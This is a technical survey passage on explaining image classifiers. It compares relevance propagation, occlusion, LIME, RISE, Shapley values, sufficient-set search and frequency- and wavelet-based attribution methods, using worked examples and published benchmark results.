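In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) attribute most of LRP's problems to small denominators. Their rule multiplies a unit's relevance by x_i w_ij and divides by the number of inputs instead of z_j, with no settings to tune. At a residual block, they rescale the relevance on each path so that its total is the same at both ends, which brings back a division that can involve small numbers.

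On a VGG16-based cat and dog classifier, they kept only the 15% of input values with the highest relevance and set the rest to zero. The classifier still got 81% of the test images right, compared with 62% using the best of the other LRP rules. They also report better results than the alpha-beta rule on ResNet-50. The epsilon rule caused numerical overflow on that network unless ε was greater than 1, and values that large gave poor maps. The gamma rule also worked badly on ResNet-50, but it did well on ResNet-18 in Zimmermann and Loho's tests, so the failure may come from the treatment of skip connections or normalization rather than the rule itself.

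Nyiri and Gibaru state that their relevance is conserved up to a common factor, but this is a weak guarantee because rescaling can make almost any map add up to the logit. The relative sizes can be wrong even in a linear network. For example, if one hidden unit copies the input a = 1, another copies b = 2, and the output is their sum, the obvious shares are in the ratio 1 to 2. Their rule multiplies by each value once at the hidden layer and again at the input, so its shares are in the ratio 1 to 4.

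### Relevance as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026) explains both gradients and the alpha-beta rules by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players move a token from the logit towards the pixels. At each unit, the player whose turn it is can stop or move the token to one of the unit's inputs. Crossing a negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. A pixel's attribution is the weighted frequency with which the token arrives there on the first player's turn, minus the frequency on the second player's.

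One version of the game reproduces the gradient. In another, the players choose each input with probability proportional to its contribution, which gives the alpha-beta rule. Montavon and colleagues had derived this rule only for an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0. The temperature setting controls how strongly the players favour large contributions. With contributions of 3 and 1, the token goes to the larger one 75% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 90% of the time at 0.5.

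On ResNet-50, a tuned version of the game placed 71.9% of its attribution on the object, against 71.1% for the gamma rule. The difference is statistically significant but very small, and the gamma rule was better at finding pixels whose removal lowers the score. In a vision transformer, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 reduced the share on the object from 72.3% to 46.1%. *Playing the Network Backward* warns that a sharper map may leave out evidence outside the object that the network used.

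### Did people choose the rules for their looks?

Critics can fairly object that researchers adjust the backward pass until the heat map shows what a person expects to see. Guillemot and colleagues openly judged maps by whether they marked the shapes a person would pick out, and Otsuki and colleagues introduced rounding because the raw maps highlighted the wrong areas. Conservation does little to prevent such adjustments. Montavon and colleagues point out that a method could spread the score evenly over all pixels, or give it all to the first pixel, and still satisfy both conservation and their requirement that no share be negative.

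One of the two main replies from defenders of LRP is theoretical. They argue that the z-plus rule follows from a Taylor expansion and that the alpha-beta rules describe the equilibrium of a game. But the expansion depends on a choice of root and on constants that are not positive. *Playing the Network Backward* also concedes that a network's architecture does not determine a single game, so the theory organises the options but does not select one.

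A better reply comes from experiments that remove pixels, which test the network's response rather than a person's expectations. The gamma rule does well on this test in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which is evidence that its maps rank pixels usefully. The test does not show that the amounts of relevance are right, because it uses only the ranking, and the benefit of rounding shows how much the scores can depend on a map's texture. There is also evidence that maps from some backward rules keep part of their structure after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones.

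Of these rules, only the plain rule derives its shares directly from the network's arithmetic, and in these networks it equals gradient times input. Every other rule produces cleaner or more stable maps by departing from that arithmetic. For example, the absolute-value split can give most of the credit to a cue that has no effect.

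## Hiding parts of the image and watching the score

A simpler approach than backward rules is to hide part of the photograph, run the network again and measure how far the score drops. Backward rules require access to the network's layers and a choice of how each layer divides its relevance, whereas this approach requires only queries, not weights or gradients. It also works with frequencies or wavelet components hidden instead of regions.

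### One patch at a time

Occlusion slides a patch of a single colour over the photograph and credits the covered area with the drop in the score:

attribution of a patch = f(photograph) − f(photograph with the patch covered)

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) ran occlusion on ResNet-50 with a grey square 29 pixels wide that moved three pixels at a time. This takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs per photograph. Covering part of a freight car in one photograph lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Occlusion and related methods usually measure the probability rather than the logit, so a drop can also come from a rise in another class's score.

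Patch size matters because hiding one part at a time misses evidence that appears twice in the photograph, as in the two-cue example. A patch large enough to cover both cues would lower the score to 0, but if the cues are far apart, no patch covers both and neither cue gets any credit.

### Random combinations of regions

LIME hides several regions at once and fits a simple formula to the results.

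1. Divide the photograph into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar colour or texture. Agarwal and Nguyen used 50.

2. Grey out a random selection of superpixels and run the network. Repeat this about 1,000 times.

3. Find the coefficients a_k that best predict the scores:

minimise Σ_j π_j · ( f(x_j) − a_0 − Σ_k a_k z_jk )²

Here z_jk is 1 if superpixel k is visible in picture j and 0 otherwise, and the weight π_j is larger for pictures closer to the original. The coefficient a_k is the attribution of superpixel k. In practice, LIME adds a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, so the map shows only a few regions.

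The weights can change the answer considerably. In the two-cue example, each cue gets 1/2 if all four combinations of cues count equally. If a picture with one cue hidden instead counts a quarter as much as the original, and the picture with both hidden counts a sixteenth as much, each cue gets only 1/5. This is because the score falls only when both cues are hidden, and that picture has little weight in the fit.

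Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without superpixels. They draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, set each cell to 0 or 1 with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and crop it at a random position. Multiplying the photograph by this mask darkens some areas and leaves others visible. A pixel's importance is the average score of the masked pictures, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each:

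S(p) = 1 / (N · E[M]) · Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(p)

In this formula, x ⊙ M_i is the photograph multiplied by mask i, pixel by pixel, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average value of a mask. Petsiuk and colleagues used 8,000 masks per photograph for ResNet-50.

RISE gives an irrelevant pixel the average score over all masks, not zero. If each cue in the two-cue example is visible half the time, both cues get 1 and an irrelevant pixel gets 0.75. Subtracting this average leaves 0.25 for each cue, half of what LIME gives when it weights all pictures equally. The same factor of one half applies to any score when each part is shown or hidden independently with equal probability. With the same parts and enough masks, RISE and an unweighted LIME fit would therefore rank the parts identically.

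The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where low deletion and high insertion scores are better.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE used eight times as many runs per photograph as LIME, so part of its lead may come from the larger budget. RISE was slightly worse than the class activation map at finding objects. On one set of photographs, the brightest pixel in its map was inside the right object's box 88.9% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the class activation map.

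Such maps can still help find mistakes. A ResNet-50 found both sheep and a cow in a photograph that contained only sheep. The RISE map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

### Optimizing the mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, one can search for the best mask. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel a value m(p) between 0 (fully hidden) and 1 (fully visible). In their "deletion game", the goal is to destroy the score while hiding as little as possible:

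minimise λ · Σ_p (1 − m(p)) + f(x masked by m)

The "preservation game" instead looks for the smallest part that keeps the score high:

minimise λ · Σ_p m(p) − f(x masked by m)

The constant λ sets the penalty for hiding or showing a pixel. If a mask can only hide or show whole cues, deletion in the two-cue example has to hide both cues, while preservation needs to keep only one, and either one will do. When both cues are necessary, as for the score g, deletion needs to hide only one, but preservation has to keep both. Using both deletion and preservation therefore distinguishes these two cases, which a single heat map would not.

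Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by following gradients for about 300 steps, so querying the network for scores isn't enough. Their first masks often exploited weaknesses in the network. The mask for a photograph of a cup had fine swirls along the rim, and another mask added sharp marks to the sky instead of removing a pole. To prevent this, they optimize a coarse 28 by 28 mask, penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring values, and shift the photograph randomly by a few pixels at each step. They also prefer to hide regions with blur rather than with grey or noise, because blur creates fewer sharp edges.

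These masks have the advantage that anyone can test the explanation by applying them. Another method had marked the back bumper as important in a photograph of a truck. When Fong and Vedaldi blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Let v(S) be the score when only the parts in S are visible. With d parts in total, the share of part i is

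φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i, and the second is the gain from adding part i to S.

For cue a in the two-cue example, S can be empty or contain b, and each case has a weight of 1/2. Adding a to the empty set raises the score by 1, and adding it to b doesn't change the score, so a gets 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. The calculation for b is the same. These equal shares add up to 1, as do the shares from Integrated Gradients, which gives 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b.

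The two methods disagree because Shapley values depend only on the scores of the four pictures in which each cue is fully present or absent, whereas Integrated Gradients uses the scores of dimmed pictures in between. If b were 5 instead of 2, Integrated Gradients would give 1/6 and 5/6, but the Shapley values would still be 1/2 each.

An exact calculation needs the score of every subset, which means 2^d runs for d parts. With 16 patches, that is 65,536 runs, which is feasible. With LIME's 50 superpixels, the runs would take over 35,000 years at a thousand per second. For the 50,176 pixels of a ResNet-50 input, the number of runs has more than 15,000 digits.

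The simplest estimate draws random orders, reveals the parts one by one and averages the gains. KernelSHAP instead uses LIME's linear fit with different weights. A picture with s of the d parts visible gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s parts. The fit must also match the scores of the full and the fully hidden picture exactly. If it included every subset, its coefficients would be the Shapley values, so a random sample of subsets gives an estimate.

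Another option is to train a second network to produce the explanation in a single pass. FastSHAP does this for Shapley values, and similar networks produce masks. Each new explanation then takes little compute, but the second network must be trained first and can introduce errors.

### Groups of pixels that work together

Both cues have a Shapley value of 1/2 for f at (1, 2) and for g at (1, 1), even though f needs only one of the cues and g needs both. Harsanyi dividends distinguish these cases. A group's dividend is the part of its score that remains after subtracting the dividends of all smaller groups within it. For a pair of cues, this is their interaction. For f, the dividends are 1 for a, 1 for b and −1 for the pair. For g, they are 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley value adds half of the pair's dividend to each cue's own dividend, which gives 1/2 in every case.

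*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives, ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j, to look for groups of pixels that interact. These derivatives measure how changing one input alters the slope for another. In a ReLU network they are zero almost everywhere, so H-Sets replaces the ReLUs with a smooth approximation. A segmentation program first divides the photograph into regions. In each region, H-Sets starts from the pixel value that Integrated Gradients ranks highest and adds those that interact strongly with it, up to 2,000 per group. It scores each group by adding up slopes along a path from the baseline, and usually returns five groups.

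Mehrotra and colleagues measured how much accuracy falls when the highest-ranked pixels are replaced with noisy estimates from neighbouring pixels. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, H-Sets scored 0.26, Integrated Gradients 0.23 and the best of the other interaction methods 0.21. But H-Sets scored only 0.18 without segmentation and 0.17 with random starting points, so its advantage over Integrated Gradients on this network depended on both segmentation and the choice of starting points. Segmentation made almost no difference for two of the three other networks on ImageNet, and none for the third.

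Another limitation of H-Sets is that it counts only second derivatives above a positive threshold. In a smoothed version of the two-cue example, the second derivative is negative because each cue makes the other less necessary. H-Sets would therefore miss redundant cues, as occlusion does.

### The smallest part that is enough

A person may not need every pixel's share of the score and may only want to see a small part of the photograph that the network would label the same way. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, built a tool called ReX for this purpose. Their causal model has a switch for each pixel, which gives the pixel either its original value or a fixed masking value. A set of pixels is an explanation if it meets two conditions:

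1. If these pixels have their original values and all others have the masking value, the network gives the original label.

2. No smaller set within it meets the first condition.

This definition is much less strict than that of Bassan and colleagues, which requires the label to stay the same whatever the other pixels contain. Even so, checking whether a set meets both conditions is co-NP-complete. An efficient exact algorithm is therefore unlikely to exist, so ReX uses an approximation.

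1. It cuts the photograph into four random rectangles and tests which combinations keep the label.

2. It gives each rectangle a "responsibility" of 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest combination that keeps the label and needs this rectangle. A rectangle that is enough by itself gets 1, and one that needs a partner gets 1/2.

3. It cuts the promising rectangles into four again, until they contain fewer than ten pixels.

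4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results.

5. It begins with a fully masked picture and restores pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

The last step works with any ranking of pixels, so Chockler and colleagues also applied it to rankings from other methods. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet photograph needed to recover the label with each method's ranking.

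| Ranking | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

For ResNet-50, 3.3% is about as many pixels as a 41-by-41 square. ReX has an advantage in this comparison because it ranks pixels by the property that the table measures. ReX took about six seconds per photograph, compared with four for Grad-CAM.

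KernelSHAP's poor result probably has more to do with the settings than with Shapley values. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) instead divided each photograph into 16 patches, allowed 512 samples, and compared each method's ranking with the effect of deleting single patches. KernelSHAP had the highest average correlation, 0.447, while RISE with 512 masks had 0.179. This test favoured KernelSHAP, which computes its values by deleting the same patches, but it shows that the method can work well when the image is divided into few enough parts.

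### Several sufficient sets in one photograph

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extends ReX to look for more than one sufficient set. Its tool, MultEx, reveals a circle of pixels at a random place and widens or moves it until the network gives the original label. It then removes unnecessary pixels and keeps a collection of sets that do not overlap.

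Of 3,923 ImageNet photographs, 3,590 (92%) had at least two separate sufficient sets for ResNet-50, and three was the most common number. The network's confidence was low for many of these sets, since a label only has to score higher than the 999 others. When every set had to retain at least 90% of the original confidence, 1,871 photographs (48%) still had at least two.

ResNet-50 labelled one photograph "tennis racket", and two of the sets MultEx found for it contained part of the racket. A third contained part of the player's shorts, and ResNet-50's confidence was slightly higher for that set (0.25) than for either of the others (about 0.23). A tool that stopped after the first set could easily have missed the shorts.

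In photographs like this, either the racket or the shorts is enough for the label, so there is no single smallest region that explains it. Showing only the racket would be accurate but misleading, because it suggests that the label depends on the racket. A heat map that spreads credit over both doesn't show that either is enough. A list of sufficient sets of pixels does, but it can be enormous. For example, if a classifier labels an image "green" whenever at least half the pixels are green, then every choice of half the pixels in an all-green image is a separate explanation.

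A sufficient set also doesn't prove that the network relied on those pixels in the full photograph. The shorts can produce the label when everything else is masked, but they may have added nothing while the racket was visible.

### Searching for the best regions

ReX looks for the smallest part of the image that keeps the label. Search-based attribution fixes the number of regions and looks for the set with the highest score. The usual greedy method divides the photograph into 64 regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. It can fail when regions matter only in combination. Neither cue raises the score g on its own, for example, so the first step gives no basis for choosing either.

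Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, propose two better ways to choose the starting regions for a greedy search. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger blocks and tests the blocks singly and in pairs. TRACE draws many random sets of regions of a fixed size, keeps the sets with the highest scores, and makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round. The greedy search then ranks the remaining regions. Every step uses only queries to the classifier.

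| Method, ResNet-101 | Insertion | Deletion | Runs per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| CoPAIR, then greedy | 0.839 | 0.145 | 3,650 |
| TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

These figures are for correctly labelled ImageNet photographs. TRACE slightly improved insertion with fewer runs, but deletion got worse. This makes sense because the search maximizes the score of the visible regions, which is what insertion measures. Starting points mattered more for the ResNet-101 version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, where CoPAIR raised insertion from 0.668 to 0.704 but deletion again got worse.

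### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

The methods so far mostly treat a large change in the score as a sign of importance. DECAF also checks whether the change has a consistent direction. It compares two pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same dog on grass and on sand. It starts both from the same uninformative picture, such as a heavy blur, reveals them in matching steps, and records the difference between their scores at each step.

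The final difference, between the two fully visible pictures, is the reference. Differences with the same sign count as evidence, and those with the opposite sign count as contradiction. If the final difference is close to zero, all the earlier differences count as fragility. For example, if the differences are 0.3, −0.1, 0.2 and finally 0.4, the average evidence is 0.225 and the average contradiction is 0.025. These add up to the average absolute difference, 0.25.

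Lei You tested this on 72 classifiers, including versions of ResNet-50, using photographs with swapped backgrounds. Separate tests showed whether each classifier relied on the background, switched to the new background's class, or was just unstable. In 8,289 comparisons where the total response was nearly equal, the largest DECAF component matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

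Matching the cases on total response removed most of the information the total could have provided, so the contrast is less impressive than it looks. The plain difference between the two finished pictures detected reliance on the background better than DECAF's evidence did, scoring 0.960 against 0.930 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Fragility was more useful. It scored 0.878 at identifying unstable cases among pairs with almost no final difference, while the total response scored 0.433.

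### Does the network respond to the mask?

All these methods draw conclusions about the original picture from altered copies. But ResNet-50 was trained on ordinary photographs without grey squares, so its response to a masked picture may depend more on the mask than on the missing content.

For example, when LIME greyed out the background of the freight car image and left the car visible, the probability fell from 0.832 to 0.003. The network may have relied heavily on the background, or the grey shapes themselves may have disrupted its prediction, and we can't tell which from the drop alone. Masks can also create false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas for a balloon.

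Chockler and colleagues reply that partly hidden objects are normal and that covering one part of a photograph leaves the other pixels unchanged. They also placed black patches on ImageNet photographs and found that 97% of the pixels in ReX's explanations for ResNet-50 lay outside the patches. However, they positioned the patches so that the label stayed the same, which excluded any patches that would have changed it. The fact that the other pixels stay unchanged doesn't answer the objection either, since the problem is how the network responds to the whole masked picture.

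Changing how the image is hidden gives a more direct test. In the experiment with swapped backgrounds, DECAF either sharpened the whole picture gradually or revealed it patch by patch. The finished pictures were identical, but the total response was nearly 80% higher with patches than with gradual sharpening. Evidence, the part of the response that agreed with the final difference, hardly changed, while fragility more than quadrupled. Much of the response therefore came from how the image was hidden.

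Blurring looks more natural than grey patches but often leaves too much information in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, and the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. They then tried infilling, where a generative model fills the gap with plausible content. The table shows how often another classifier, Inception-v3, still recognised the bird after they replaced it in 1,000 photographs.

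| Replacement for the bird | Still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Infilling | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Infilling removed more evidence than grey or blur and produced the most realistic pictures. Noise lowered the classifier's accuracy further, so low accuracy does not by itself show that a replacement is good. When Agarwal and Nguyen added infilling to occlusion, LIME and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method, the maps were about as accurate as before or better, and were less sensitive to settings such as patch size.

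But infilling gives little credit to a region that the generative model can predict from its surroundings, even if the classifier used that region heavily. If a patch covers part of a freight car, for example, the generative model may paint the missing part back in, and the score hardly drops. The explanation also depends on what the generative model has learned. Infilling is also slow. At 0.2 seconds per picture, the 4,356 patches of a single occlusion map would take almost 15 minutes.

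It is sensible to repeat the explanation with several replacements for the hidden pixels. If a region matters with grey, blur and infilling, the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one kind of mask.

This precaution is harder to apply to sufficient sets, which for ResNet-50 leave only a few percent of the photograph visible. Agarwal and Nguyen found that their infilling model could replace a bird with background, but when it filled the space around a bird, it generated feathers and beaks instead of background, adding evidence for the label.

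## Dividing the image into frequencies, wavelets or class-neutral parts

Hiding regions works best when the evidence is confined to a few places, such as a rooster's comb. But evidence such as the colour of a pepper, the texture of fur or faint noise can cover the whole image. Kadar and Gilboa (2024), in *DXAI*, argue that heat maps explain such cases badly. Some maps highlight a few patches and miss the rest of the evidence, while others highlight almost everything, so the viewer learns nothing from them.

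Suppose a classifier separates clean photographs from noisy ones. A pixel value of 120 may consist of 117 from the scene and 3 from the noise. Only the 3 matters to the classification, but a heat map has one number per pixel, so it cannot show which part of the value influenced the prediction. Even a perfect attribution would produce a map that is bright all over.

The alternative is to divide the score among component images that add up to the original, each with its own adjustable weight. The components can come from a fixed mathematical decomposition, such as one into waves or wavelets, or from a network that learns to separate what the classifier uses from what it doesn't.

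### Waves and wavelets

The Fourier transform writes a row of d pixels as a sum of waves. It computes one coefficient per frequency, and a second formula rebuilds the pixels from the coefficients:

X_k = Σ_i x_i e^(−2πjki/d)

x_i = (1/d) Σ_k X_k e^(2πjki/d)

Here j is the square root of −1. The size of X_k gives the strength of a wave with k cycles across the row, and its angle gives the position of the wave's peaks. Coefficients k and d − k describe the same wave. Low frequencies carry broad shading, and high frequencies carry edges, fine texture and noise. Every wave runs across the whole row, so a coefficient shows how fine a pattern is but not where it is in the row.

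Wavelets are short patterns that are zero outside a small area, so their coefficients show both frequency and location. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, needs only averages and differences. For example, if a row of four pixels has values 8, 6, 1 and 1, the first pair has an average of 7 and a difference of 2, and the second pair has an average of 1 and a difference of 0.

1. Average each pair of neighbours, which gives 7 and 1. Half the difference within each pair is 1 and 0.

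2. Do the same with the two averages. Their average is 4, and half their difference is 3.

The coefficients 4, 3, 1 and 0 are enough to rebuild the row. The table shows the row as a sum of waves and as a sum of wavelets.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Both: average | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Fourier: one cycle | 3.5 | 2.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |
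| Fourier: two cycles | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wavelet: coarse step | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| Wavelet: fine detail, left | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wavelet: fine detail, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last wavelet coefficient is zero because the last two pixels are equal. Photographs are mostly smooth areas separated by edges, so most of their fine coefficients are close to zero. For a photograph, the transform runs along both rows and columns, which gives each scale horizontal, vertical and diagonal details.

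Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution for Diverse Modalities and Models* that frequencies have another advantage over pixels, a neutral baseline. Their reason is that setting a wave's strength to zero removes it, while a pixel set to black is still a pixel. This is unconvincing mathematically, because an image is also a sum of single-pixel images, and setting one pixel to zero removes exactly one term from that sum. The argument is more convincing as a point about meaning, since "no fine texture" is easier to understand as an absence than "black here". But the lowest frequency is the average brightness, and setting that to zero is no more neutral than painting pixels black.

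### Removing one frequency at a time

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, applied occlusion to frequencies. They set all components of one frequency to zero, rebuilt the image and recorded the drop in the logit. They used the cosine transform, which is closely related to the Fourier transform but avoids complex numbers. They compared CIFAR-10 versions of ResNet-50 trained normally and adversarially.

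The lowest frequency mattered most to every network. The ordinary network also relied on middle and high frequencies, whose scores were close to zero in the adversarially trained networks. In one example image, removing any one of the three frequencies that mattered most to the ordinary network made a change that people would struggle to see. A pixel heat map could not have shown this, because every frequency covers every pixel.

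Wang and colleagues connect the result to adversarial perturbations. They attacked a different network, VGG-19, with four methods on 200 images, and all four changed mainly the middle and high frequencies. However, they measured each change relative to the original coefficient. Photographs contain little high-frequency content, so the same absolute change is a larger relative change at high frequencies.

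Their theoretical argument is weaker. They prove that the total change in pixel values is at least |X_0 − X′_0|, the change in the lowest-frequency coefficient, and conclude that an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed should prefer high frequencies. But the total change is also at least |X_k − X′_k| for every other k, because the factors e^(−2πjki/d) all have size 1, so the bound gives an attacker no reason to prefer any frequency.

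The frequencies that matter also depend on the network. In *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) disturbed the low and high frequencies of images separately and used the resulting images to build pixel heat maps. Across five ImageNet networks, insertion scores differed by 19–36% between the best and worst balance of the two bands, and the best balance favoured high frequencies in two networks. Choosing the balance separately for each photograph gave insertion scores up to 24.4% higher than the strongest competing method. The output is still a map of pixels, so it cannot show what the important texture looks like.

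### CartoonX keeps as little of the picture as possible

CartoonX simplifies a photograph as far as it can without changing the network's output. Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, took the idea of a mask that preserves the prediction and applied it to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. Let h be the photograph's coefficients, s a mask with values between 0 and 1, and v random noise. The altered picture is

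y = W⁻¹( s·h + (1 − s)·v )

where W⁻¹ rebuilds an image from its coefficients. CartoonX then looks for the mask that minimises

(average distance between the outputs for x and y) + λ Σ_k s_k

The first term preserves the prediction, and the second penalizes every coefficient kept. At each scale, the noise has the same mean and spread as the photograph's coefficients. The search takes 2,000 gradient steps.

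The explanation is a simplified version of the image rather than a heat map. Representing a smooth area takes only a few coefficients, while a sharp edge takes many. The network probably needed the edges that remain, and could do without the detail missing from blurry areas. In a photograph of a basketball player, the crowd became blurry while the player and the basket stayed recognisable.

Kolek and colleagues tested CartoonX on two ImageNet networks, MobileNetV3-Small and VGG16. Its explanations were most interesting when the network was wrong. MobileNetV3-Small labelled a man holding a dog as "diaper", and CartoonX's simplified picture looks like a man holding a baby. The same network labelled a dog on a leopard-patterned armchair as "Egyptian cat", and in the simplified picture the dog's head and the chair together look like a cat. These accounts are plausible, but they depend on what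 a person sees in a blurry picture. Kolek and colleagues also show failures that nobody could interpret.

On 100 random photographs, CartoonX preserved the network's output using a smaller share of the wavelet coefficients than the share of pixels that pixel methods needed. Randomly chosen wavelet coefficients did no better than randomly chosen pixels, so switching from pixels to wavelets does not explain the gain on its own. A stronger baseline would keep the largest coefficients first, as image compression does.

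CartoonX uses one mask value for all three colour channels and produces a grey picture, so it cannot show that a pepper's colour decided its label. It is also slow, taking 45 seconds per image on one graphics card, against half a second for Integrated Gradients. The explanations became much less meaningful when Kolek and colleagues replaced the noise with zeros, which suggests that a coefficient of zero is not a naturally neutral baseline.

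### Scoring regions of the wavelet transform

*Assessment of the Reliability of a Model's Decision* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) introduces wavelet scale attribution, which scores every region of the wavelet transform instead of searching for one mask.

1. Compute the photograph's wavelet transform and lay a grid of 28 by 28 cells over it. Each cell covers coefficients of similar position, scale and direction.

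2. Weaken the cells by random amounts, rebuild the picture and run the network. With the recommended setting, this takes 8 × (784 + 2) = 6,288 runs per photograph.

3. Give each cell its total Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the score that involves this cell, alone or together with others:

T_k = (average variance of the score when only cell k varies) / (total variance of the score)

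In the two-cue example, let each cue be present or absent with equal probability. The score is 0 in one case out of four, so its variance is 0.1875. Varying a changes the score only when b is absent, which gives an average variance of 0.125. The index is therefore 0.125/0.1875 = 2/3 for a, and the same for b. The method detects redundant cues, which occluding one part at a time misses. However, the indices add up to 4/3 because both include the interaction between a and b. They are also never negative, so they don't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

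The table gives results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Predicts effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.112 |
| RISE | 0.143 | 0.517 | 0.074 |
| Sobol indices of image regions | 0.144 | 0.428 | 0.108 |
| Wavelet scale attribution | 0.017 | 0.460 | 0.191 |
| The same, summed into a pixel map | 0.221 | 0.440 | −0.037 |

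The method's lead disappears when its scores are converted back to pixels. Kasmi and colleagues attribute the lead to how much the prediction depends on coarse scales. This makes the comparison uneven, because removing one coarse region of the wavelet transform damages the whole image, while removing a few pixels does not. The method also did less well on VGG16, where its insertion score was only 0.150.

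The details the scores give about single photographs are more useful than the ranking. In a picture of a fox, the ear mattered at two scales, as fur one or two pixels wide and as an outline two to four pixels wide, while the hind leg mattered only as a coarse shape. Such findings do not carry over to the whole class. Kasmi and colleagues compared 50 explanations in each of 20 ImageNet classes and found that two photographs of the same class were no more alike in the scales that mattered than two random photographs.

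### The gradient of a wavelet coefficient

The Wavelet Attribution Method, which Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2025), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, introduced, replaces the thousands of runs with gradients. An image is a sum of wavelet patterns ψ_k, each multiplied by its coefficient z_k:

x_i = Σ_k z_k ψ_k(i)

Raising z_k by a small amount raises pixel i by ψ_k(i) times that amount. Each pixel then changes the logit according to its own slope, and the chain rule adds up these effects:

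∂f/∂z_k = Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i) · ψ_k(i)

The gradient for a wavelet coefficient is therefore the sum of the pixel gradients, each weighted by the wavelet's value at that pixel. One backward pass gives the pixel gradients, and a linear step converts them into wavelet gradients.

Suppose the logit for the row 8, 6, 1, 1 is half the difference between the first two pixels, 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. Gradient times input gives these pixels scores of 4 and −3, as if one strongly supported the class and the other strongly opposed it. In wavelet form, the slopes for the average and the coarse step are both 0, and the slope for the left fine detail is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1. That detail has a coefficient of 1, so it gets the whole score of 1. This shows more directly than the pixel scores that the network responds to the contrast between two neighbouring pixels.

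Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues offer two versions. One averages the slopes over noisy copies, and the other follows Integrated Gradients. The second satisfies completeness because it is Integrated Gradients applied to the function f(W⁻¹(z)). Their proof excludes Haar wavelets because these have sharp jumps. This seems unnecessary, since the rebuilt pixels depend linearly on the coefficients whatever the wavelet's shape.

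On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a small ResNet, the noise-averaging wavelet version scored 0.438 on insertion minus deletion and the other wavelet version scored 0.344, against 0.134 for Grad-CAM and 0.000 for Integrated Gradients on pixels. The wavelet versions' scores come from inserting and deleting wavelet coefficients. At predicting the effect of removal, they scored 0.215 and 0.170, both below the 0.228 of Integrated Gradients on pixels. The wavelet results are identical to eight decimals for three families of wavelets, which is strange because different wavelets give different coefficients.

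Adding up the attributions at each scale shows how much the network relies on that scale. On average over 1,000 photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ResNets did. Wavelet scale attribution and, on CIFAR-10, frequency occlusion showed the same pattern. Because these methods measure importance in quite different ways, this is the best-supported finding here about frequencies and robustness.

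### Large components look important

Many of the high scores in this field could arise simply because photographs concentrate most of their content in a few coarse components. Deleting those components first ruins the picture and inserting them first soon restores it, so a method could score well without using any information about the network.

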